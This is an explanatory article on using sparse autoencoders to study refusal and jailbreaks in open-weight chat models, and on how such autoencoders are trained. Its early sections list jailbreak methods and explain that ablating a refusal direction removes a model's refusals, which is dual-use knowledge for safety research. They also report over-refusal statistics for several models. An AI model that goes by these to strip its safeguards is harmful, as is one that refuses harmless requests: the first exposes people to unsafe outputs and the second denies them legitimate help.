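# Sparse Autoencoders for Analysing Refusal and Jailbreaks in Open Language Models

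## Refusal, jailbreaks and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active units, out of many thousands. People can often interpret a unit by looking at the text that activates it. Researchers have used these units to study refusal, where a chat model declines a request, and jailbreaks, the methods users find to make it comply anyway.

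This work depends on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download them. Most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data, so open-weight models are not necessarily open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Someone who has the weights can record the numbers that pass between the model's layers and change them while the model is writing, which nobody can do through a chat window. The same access makes safeguards easier to remove, and a developer can't recall weights after release. The best open-weight models are only several months behind the leading closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). SAE studies of refusal often use smaller,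 older models, chiefly Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### Chat models, refusal and jailbreaks

Developers make a chat model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. Post-training then adapts the base model to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. The resulting chat model still predicts text, but it behaves like one side of a conversation because of the chat template, a fixed layout whose control tokens mark who is speaking and where each message ends.

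Chat templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a base model but use different control tokens. Either model performs far worse with the wrong ones. Many templates end with a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Researchers studying refusal often examine the model's activity at these closing tokens because they come after the whole request and before the first word of the answer.

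Refusal in the narrow sense is a reply that declines a harmful request, often with a stock phrase such as "I cannot help". Chat models decline other requests too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also examined requests that exceed the model's abilities, requests too vague to answer, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates over-refusal with the question of how to kill a Python process, which is harmless but whose wording resembles a harmful request.

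One might expect a model that refuses too much to be safe at least. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, checked 21 open-weight chat models and found almost no relation between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it answers toxic ones unsafely (the correlation was −0.03). Four of their models on the benchmark OR-Bench show the spread:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
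| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The language models used as graders agreed much more about over-refusal than about unsafe answers, so the right-hand column is less reliable. Even so, a raw refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, and anyone who alters a model to refuse more or less has to measure both over-refusal and unsafe answers.

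A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several kinds: writing the request in a cipher, putting examples of compliant answers before it, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and breaking the task into pieces that each look innocent. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) adds adversarial suffixes (strings appended to the request) and rephrasings that make the request sound benign. Many leading models now resist most of the kinds in the safety report, though new ones keep appearing. All of these methods work through the input alone, but if a model's weights are open, an attacker can also change its internal activity directly.

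### The residual stream and superposition

All of these models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a numerical code for the token. Each layer computes an update with its attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and another with its MLP block, which works on one token at a time. It adds both to the vector. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

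z′ = z + attention(z)

z_next = z′ + MLP(z′)

Later layers get the results of earlier ones only through this stream. If early layers detect that a request concerns fraud, and that affects the reply, the information has to be in the stream. An *activation* is the stream's vector of values at a given layer and token. In the small Pythia models used in early SAE work, an activation has 512 or 1,024 coordinates.

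There is little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent "fraud". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why with a thought experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If you apply a random invertible linear transformation to a vector of this kind and undo it in the weights that read the vector, the model behaves identically, but the coordinates are completely different. The coordinates inside an MLP block, called neurons, do have a special status, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. This seems to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

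The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the model itself represents, and the working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, measuring one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

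Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

Those were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said they were unsure how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't settle the question either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that such neurons also appear when features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Still, if every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, one can try to recover the list. Mathematicians had studied that problem for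 decades as sparse dictionary learning.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used SAEs for this purpose. An SAE takes an activation x and passes it through an encoder and then a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the bias vectors b_enc and b_dec during training. The encoder's output f has many more entries than x, but the function σ sets negative entries to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too, so only a few are non-zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by the corresponding column of W_dec and adds up the results. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping the number of non-zero entries in f low.

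A *latent* is an entry of f together with its column of W_dec. The entry is the latent's activation strength, and the column is its decoder direction. The *dictionary* is the full set of decoder directions, and its *width* is the number of directions it contains. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 with widths from about 16,000 to about a million. They use the word "latent" to distinguish the units of an SAE from the features of the model. The distinction matters because a latent may not match a feature.

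Two numbers describe how well an SAE does its job. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. *Unexplained variance* (FVU, for "fraction of variance unexplained") is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0. One that always returns the mean has an FVU of 1.

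In a two-dimensional example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activation (4, 3) with two latents, at strengths 4 and 3. A third latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6) could rebuild it alone at strength 5, because 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). Both reconstructions are exact, but training for sparsity favours the one with fewer active latents. That is the right answer if the text behind (4, 3) contained a single concept, but if it contained two concepts that often occur together, the SAE has merged them into one latent, and neither L0 nor FVU will reveal this.

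The encoder needs its own weights to pick the right latent. Suppose the model also produces the activations (4, 0) and (0, 3), the three latents have encoder weights (1, −4/3), (−3/4, 1) and (5/4, 5/3) with constants 0, 0 and −5, and σ sets negative values to zero. Then (4, 3) gives the strengths (0, 0, 5), (4, 0) gives (4, 0, 0), and (0, 3) gives (0, 3, 0). One latent is active each time, so L0 is 1, and FVU is 0. None of the encoder weights equals its latent's decoder direction, because each latent has to output zero on the activations that the other latents represent. Deleting the second latent makes the SAE return (0, 0) for (0, 3), a squared error of 9. The three activations have a total squared distance of about 16.7 from their mean, so FVU rises to 0.54.

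Cunningham and colleagues found a real latent that is about as concrete, firing mostly on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream weakened the prediction of "s" as the next token, as in "let's", more than any other prediction. They also had a language model describe latents from sample text, then scored how well each description predicted the latent's activity on other text. On average, the latents scored better than raw coordinates or the directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage nearly vanished in the model's last layer. However, Shi and colleagues warn that the network may not use a feature that people can describe well. The apostrophe latent is convincing because removing it changed the output as its description would suggest.

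### The refusal direction and what it leaves open

The best-known account of refusal needs no SAE at all. Arditi and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at a chosen layer and token, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

This difference in means is the *refusal direction*. Write r̂ for the same direction scaled to length 1. Two interventions then test what it does:

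steering: x → x + α r̂

ablation: x → x − (x · r̂) r̂

*Steering* adds the direction to the activations during generation, with a strength α that the researcher sets. *Ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For example, ablating (1, 0) from the activation (4, 3) leaves (0, 3). With an SAE, researchers can steer with a latent's decoder direction, or ablate a latent by setting its strength to zero before decoding.

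Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These 2024 results suggested that one direction largely governed refusal, but later work, including that of Joad and colleagues, found several. Joad and colleagues computed each direction from only 32 prompts of each kind and used further prompts to choose the layer and token. The steering strength doesn't carry over between models. They set α to 100 for Gemma 2 9B and to 2.5 for Llama 3 8B.

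The refusal direction can show that a model is about to refuse, but not what the model recognised in the request or why that led to a refusal. It is an average over many harmful requests, so it captures what they have in common and obscures what distinguishes a request about fraud from one about violence. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the write-up of a two-week research sprint, divides the process into three stages. Early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into words. Arditi and colleagues had identified only the middle stage.

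SAEs are meant to help with the stage before the refusal signal. In the same sprint, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for a strategy for hugging a person, and the model answered. They calculated which latents at layer 5 would most raise the refusal signal at layer 15. The top three related to sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Steering with the sexual-content latent made the model refuse, citing sexually explicit material. Steering with an infectious-disease latent made it refuse a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and the refusal mentioned a dangerous pathogen.

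A difference in means can't provide this kind of detail, but the evidence is slight. The researchers wrote the three prompts themselves, close to the border of refusal, and the model complied with all of them until they intervened. The experiment therefore identifies concepts that could tip the model into refusing, which may not be the ones at work when it refuses without intervention. The stated reasons are even weaker evidence, because a model steered into refusing will usually produce some justification. Yeo and colleagues went further and tried to separate *harm latents*, which respond to harmful content in the request, from *refusal latents*, which are involved in the decision to refuse. If the two are distinct, a jailbreak might work by preventing the model from detecting the harm or by blocking the refusal after the model has detected it, and a defender would want to know which.

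The main alternative for reading a concept out of a model is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. A researcher fits the weights to labelled examples, such as activations on harmful and harmless requests, so a probe tests for a property chosen in advance. An SAE learns its directions from unlabelled activations, so it may find a concept that nobody thought to look for, but it may also miss the one the researcher wants to study.

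Usable SAEs exist for some open models. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and there are public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these were trained on the base models, and only a few on the chat models that refuse requests. Other models may have none. Joad and colleagues found no public SAE for Qwen-7B-Chat, so they left it out of that part of their study.

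## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Training an SAE means recording a language model's activations on a large body of text and fitting the SAE to them, without changing the language model. Researchers who want to use an SAE to study refusal in a model without a public one have to train it themselves. Those who download an SAE depend on someone else's choice of layer, text and number of active latents, which affects which latents they will find.

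### Collecting the activations

An SAE is normally trained on activations from one site in one layer of one model. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. For refusal, the residual stream is the obvious site because it contains the refusal direction. The layer is harder to choose. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected to find many features that did not yet specialise in predicting the next token. That layer may be too late for studying why a model refuses, since early and middle layers seem to determine whether it does.

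The researcher then runs text through the model and records the activation at each token. Lieberum and colleagues used text like the model's pre-training data and skipped the special tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence. They shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have similar activations. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much more, but did not check.

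The activations also need a common scale. Their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the same sparsity penalty could be far too strong at one layer and negligible at another. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the activations from a site by a fixed number that made their mean squared length 1. After training, they rescaled the SAE's weights so that users could feed it raw activations.

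Activations take up far more space than text. Eight billion of them from one site in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, or roughly 14 kilobytes per token. Even so, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the language model over the text again. Storing them is worthwhile when training several SAEs on the same activations. Generating activations during training and then discarding them can be better when disk space is limited or all the settings are known in advance.

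### Enforcing sparsity

Each training step computes reconstructions for a batch of activations, measures a loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The loss always includes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². With that term alone, the SAE could use thousands of latents per token, so training also needs a way to keep most of them at zero. The three main methods for doing this differ in how they treat the *pre-activations* z = W_enc x + b_enc, which are the encoder's values before the function σ.

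**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** This is the oldest method, and the one that Cunningham and colleagues used:

f = max(z, 0)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of f. It stands in for L0, the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Halving the encoder's outputs and doubling the length of the decoder directions halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers usually hold every decoder direction at length 1. A more serious problem is *shrinkage*, in which the penalty weakens necessary latents as well as switching off unnecessary ones. Suppose one latent alone should represent an activation, at strength a, and the encoder gives it strength f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. *Improving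 Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of λ = 1, where a latent that should have strength 1 gets only 1/2. With the same λ, a latent that should have strength 5 gets 4.5.

To measure shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and each token's set of active latents fixed and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, these were higher on average than the encoder's strengths. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test, the strengths rose by nearly a quarter, which closed 91% of the SAE's reconstruction gap. Correcting the strengths after training doesn't fully solve the problem, because training with L1 can also produce worse directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore built a "gated" SAE that computes which latents are active separately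 from how strong they are, and applied the L1 penalty only to the first computation. It needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

**TopK.** Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether:

f = z for the k largest entries of z, and 0 for the rest

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Nothing in a TopK SAE pushes the strengths down, and in the test above they showed no bias in either direction. The researcher also sets L0 directly by choosing k, whereas an L1 penalty requires trying several values of λ. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, regardless of how complicated its activation is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes only the average number of latents per token across a batch, which improved the reconstructions.

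TopK also makes the latents compete, since whether one is active depends on the strength of the others. This could mislead someone studying jailbreaks, because a long role-play prompt that raises many other latents can push a harm latent out of the top k. The harm latent then reads zero, although its pre-activation has not changed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) avoids this competition by training an SAE with k = 64, then replacing TopK with a fixed threshold when reading the latents, so that each can be computed independently.

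**JumpReLU with an L0 penalty.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a threshold θ from the start and learned it during training:

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose that 5 and 4 are real signals and that 0.4 and 0.3 are noise:

| Rule | Pre-activations (5, 0.4, 0.3, −2) | Pre-activations (5, 4, 0.3, −2) |
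| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | (5, 0.4, 0.3, 0) | (5, 4, 0.3, 0) |
| ReLU with biases lowered by 0.5 | (4.5, 0, 0, 0) | (4.5, 3.5, 0, 0) |
| TopK with k = 1 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 4, 0, 0) |

Plain ReLU lets the noise through. Lowering the biases removes the noise but also shrinks the signals. TopK keeps the first signal at full strength but loses the second, while JumpReLU keeps both at full strength.

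The difficulty with JumpReLU is learning the thresholds. If θ moves by a tiny amount, then for almost every token the same latents stay active at the same strengths, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. But the *average* loss over all possible tokens does change, because there are always some tokens whose pre-activation lies right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the gradient of this average:

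gradient for θ_i = (R_i − λ) × p_i(θ_i)

Here p_i(θ_i) is the density of latent i's pre-activations at the threshold, and R_i is roughly how much the squared error would rise if the latent switched off for tokens at the threshold. Training therefore raises the threshold when a borderline activation reduces the error by less than the penalty λ, and lowers it when the activation reduces the error by more.

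To estimate this from a batch, they used a *straight-through estimator*, which substitutes an invented gradient for the real one. The SAE computes its output with the sharp jump as usual. In the gradient calculation, the software treats the jump as a slope of width ε:

slope of the active count with respect to θ = −1/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise

slope of f with respect to θ = −θ/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise

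If ε is too small, very few tokens fall inside the window and the estimate is too noisy to train the threshold. If ε is too large, the estimate is biased. A value of 0.001 worked well on normalised activations. The count affects only the thresholds, so the rest of the SAE is trained only to reconstruct the activations, as in TopK.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same L0, and better than gated SAEs. Five raters who didn't know which design each latent came from found all three designs about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a mild improvement, which seems right. Switching from an L1 penalty to either TopK or JumpReLU matters more than choosing between those two.

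### The recipes of Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe how they trained JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. With the L0 penalty above, a researcher picks λ and finds out the resulting L0 only by training. McDougall and colleagues replaced it with a quadratic penalty around a target L0*:

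penalty = λ × (2 / L0*) × (number of active latents − L0*)²

This pushes L0 down when it is above the target and up when it is below. Their targets for single-layer SAEs run from 10 to 150. They chose the factor 2/L0* so that the push would roughly equal that of the ordinary penalty when L0 is twice the target. The printed formula makes the push four times as strong, which a smaller λ can correct.

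Training starts from random decoder directions of length 1. The encoder is initially the transpose of the decoder, so each latent at first reads from and writes to the same direction, but training can then change the two separately. All thresholds start at 0.001 and all biases at zero. Each step uses a batch of 4,096 activations. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, rises to 7×10⁻⁵ over the first 1,000 steps and is the same for every SAE in the release.

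The sparsity coefficient λ rises from zero to its full value over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million activations. This warm-up gives the directions time to form before the penalty starts switching latents off. In the first Gemma Scope, it took only 10,000 steps. After every update, the software rescales the decoder directions to length 1 so that strengths are comparable between latents. An L0 penalty does not require this rescaling, because longer directions would not reduce it.

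McDougall and colleagues added a smaller penalty on latents that fire too often, and used Matryoshka training, which aims to make large dictionaries better organised. For the chat models, they continued training the finished base-model SAEs on conversations.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a simpler recipe for SAEs on the residual stream of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The recipe sets k to 50 or 100, so it needs no sparsity coefficient warm-up and no learned thresholds. An auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32 keeps latents from dying.

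The Qwen Team also removed activations with extremely large norms, which appeared mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence. Because the training loss uses squared error, an activation with 100 times the usual norm can contribute 10,000 times the error, and the SAE would use its capacity to reconstruct such outliers. Gao and colleagues' method of scaling every activation to norm 1 also prevents this, but it discards the differences in norm. With filtering, the SAE isn't trained on the activations that are removed, so anyone averaging its latents over a whole prompt should probably leave out the first token.

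Gemma Scope 2 also includes two types of model related to the SAE. A *transcoder* uses a sparse layer of latents to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it approximates a computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single state. When attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between latents in different transcoders are linear, which makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. A *crosscoder* is trained jointly on activations from several sites, here several layers of one model, and can use one latent to represent a feature that spans those layers. In McDougall and colleagues' version, each latent reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones. A *cross-layer transcoder* combines the two ideas by predicting the MLP outputs of many layers.

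### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

FVU measures how much of the activation the SAE misses, but not how much the missing part affects the language model's predictions. To measure that effect, researchers replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, run the later layers on x̂, and check how much worse the model predicts text. The *delta loss* is the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The Gemma Scope researchers computed delta loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens for both releases.

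SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU at all three sites but a higher delta loss in the residual stream. They suggest this is because one block's output is only a small part of the stream. This matters for refusal because most of the relevant SAEs are in the residual stream.

Some papers report the *loss recovered* instead:

loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) ÷ (H_zero − H_original)

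H_original is the unmodified model's loss, H_SAE is the loss with the SAE spliced in, and H_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. The score is usually close to 100% because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that the increase caused by the SAE is small in comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

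One remedy is to train on the model's predictions directly. In *end-to-end* training, the loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities with the SAE are from those without it. This is expensive, because every step has to run the language model forwards and backwards. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that a short fine-tuning stage at the end of ordinary training was enough. McDougall and colleagues used a version of it for a few of their SAEs:

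loss = (‖x − x̂‖² + α β KL) ÷ (1 + β)

The factor α equals the squared error divided by the KL divergence. The software recomputes α for each batch so that the two terms have the same size and β sets their relative weight. Karvonen's version has β = 1.

Karvonen cut the delta loss by 20–50% using 25 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the method mostly matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, though it did worse at k = 20. The saving can be much larger, because training six SAEs end to end at a middle layer can require up to 48 times as much computation in the language model. The extra passes multiply the computation by four, it doubles because the model can't stop at the middle layer, and it grows another sixfold because the SAEs can't share activations. Keeping the squared error in the loss is important because the model can produce similar predictions from quite different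 activations, and an SAE trained on KL alone drifts away from the model's real activations.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning improves the latents themselves, since it raised some scores for how well they match concepts and lowered others. The KL term also rewards accurate predictions on the fine-tuning text, so if that text contains few refusals, the term does little to improve how the SAE represents refusal.

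### No agreed measure of quality

L0, FVU and delta loss describe the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, but an SAE can score perfectly on all three and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation, which would have an L0 of 1 and zero error. McDougall and colleagues state that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

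Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tried to fill the gap with eight metrics, and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Besides loss recovered, the metrics include:

- **Automated interpretability:** a version of the test by Cunningham and colleagues, which scores a language model's descriptions of latents.
- **Sparse probing:** a classifier that sees only one or a few latents tries to recognise a labelled concept.
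- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** researchers switch off a few latents to remove an unwanted association, such as gender in a classifier of professions.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** researchers switch off the latents for one concept and check that classifiers for other concepts still work.

Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores elsewhere. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at rebuilding activations but better at separating concepts.

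Some of these metrics are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored SAEs throughout training and found that SCR and TPP fell over time when the test switched off 500 latents. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either metric. This also weakens one of the mixed results on KL fine-tuning, where SCR was among the scores that dropped. When Chanin compared four close variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores showed differences that could confidently be separated from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most dependable of the other three was a version of sparse probing with 113 classification tasks.

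None of SAEBench's eight metrics concerns refusal, and nearly all of them use base models. A researcher who plans to explain refusals with an SAE could test it more directly by replacing the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking whether the model still refuses the same requests. If it doesn't, part of what drives the refusal is in the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

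### What training costs

Training a single SAE for one layer of a small model takes a modest amount of compute. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin trained some SAEs on 300 million tokens and others on 1.5 billion. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used only 50 million tokens to train BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer. Improving an existing SAE can take even less compute. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports fitting a more flexible activation function to a finished SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 22 minutes of fine-tuning on 20.5 million tokens, using a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, 300 million tokens would take between five and six hours.

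The computation and storage needed multiply with the width of the dictionary, the size of the model and the number of layers. A single SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with 32 latents per activation coordinate has about 1.07 billion weights (4,096 × 4,096 × 32 × 2). For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, using over a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement of the second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, a scale that few groups outside large companies could match.

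Sharing an SAE between layers with similar activations reduces the compute needed for training. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, measured the average angle between the residual-stream activations of different layers and grouped the closest layers together. They trained one SAE per group on activations from randomly chosen layers in that group. If running the language model takes compute A and training one SAE takes compute T, the total for L layers in G groups falls from A + LT to A + GT.

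Using fewer groups saves more computation but puts less similar layers together. To choose the number of groups, G, Ghilardi and colleagues took the largest distance between any two layers in each group and averaged it over the groups. They used the smallest G that kept this average below 0.2, because reconstruction worsened faster above that value. On three Pythia models, grouping saved between 42% and 54% of the computation and raised FVU by about 0.015. It also gave lower FVU than training a smaller SAE for every layer with the same amount of computation. Automated interpretability scores barely changed.

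The largest of these models had only a billion parameters, and none was a chat model. Sharing one SAE across layers could also obscure the step that matters most for refusal. If the model detects harm in one layer and selects refusal a few layers later, the shared SAE has to represent both stages with the same number of latents that a separate SAE would use for one.

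## Dead, overactive and missing latents

Some latents in a large dictionary never activate, and others activate on so much text that they are hard to interpret. Many concepts have no latent at all. Each of these faults can mislead someone looking for the latents behind a refusal.

### Why latents die

A *dead latent* is one that has not activated over a stated number of tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of 10 million tokens for its SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues used the same number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 100 million activations.

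A latent that stops firing tends to stay dead because training can no longer change it. Let d_i be its decoder direction and w_i its row of encoder weights. On a single token, the gradients of the squared error are:

gradient for d_i = −2 f_i (x − x̂)

gradient for w_i = −2 (d_i · (x − x̂)) x if the latent is active, and 0 otherwise

When a latent's activation f_i is zero, the gradients of the reconstruction loss for its encoder and decoder weights are also zero. An L1 penalty doesn't help, since it only affects active latents. Lowering the threshold could revive a dead JumpReLU latent, but training adjusts a threshold only when some pre-activation is very close to it.

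Some latents are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of an activation with one coordinate that is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts with a pre-activation near −10, and the other coordinates vary too little to raise it above zero. A latent with a weight of +0.01 starts near +10 and fires on every input. In a TopK SAE, latents of this second kind fill all k places, so others die even if their pre-activations are never negative.

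The share of latents that start with a negative pre-activation on all of 100,000 tokens depends on the size of the mean activation μ relative to the variation around it, γ = ‖μ‖ ÷ ‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The share is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is one in 100,000 at γ = 1 and about 30% at γ = 8.

Subtracting the mean before encoding removes the problem, which is also less common in language models than elsewhere. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, but the same set-up left over 70% of latents dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model. In language models, large numbers of dead latents have appeared mostly in very wide dictionaries. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs with 1, 4 and 34 million latents, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead,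 which left about 12 million live latents in the largest.

### Bringing them back

The early remedy was resampling, which gives a dead latent new weights. Bricken and colleagues did this at four points in training. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead latent with probability proportional to the square of the loss, which favoured badly reconstructed inputs. They scaled that input to length 1 and used it as the latent's decoder direction. They gave the encoder weights the same direction at a fifth of the average length for live latents and set the bias to zero, so the new latent fired only weakly at first. They also cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients for those weights. Resampling produced more interpretable latents, but the loss jumped each time, and resampling too often made training diverge.

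Gao and colleagues instead tried to prevent latents from dying by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as the Gemma Scope 2 recipe also does. This probably works because each latent then fires on activations that its own decoder direction helps to reconstruct, so the first gradients strengthen it. If the two directions were unrelated, about half the latents would initially make the reconstruction worse, and training would tend to stop them from firing.

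They also added an auxiliary loss, called AuxK. It flags the latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens, takes the 512 with the highest pre-activations on the current token, and uses them to rebuild what the live latents missed:

e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z, using only those 512 dead latents

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

The dead latents now contribute to a loss, so they get a gradient that pulls them towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly. This adds about 10% to the computation.

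Without the auxiliary loss or the transposed start, up to 90% of latents died in an SAE with 2 million latents trained on GPT-2 small. With both, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, which is still about 1.1 million. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and dictionary sizes differ, but the GPT-2 test also showed that the two remedies accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

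AuxK can't revive a latent whose pre-activation is always negative, because it sets negative pre-activations to zero before reconstructing the error. Simon and colleagues found that such latents recover only as the SAE's shared bias slowly approaches the mean activation. AuxK mainly prevents more latents from dying this way.

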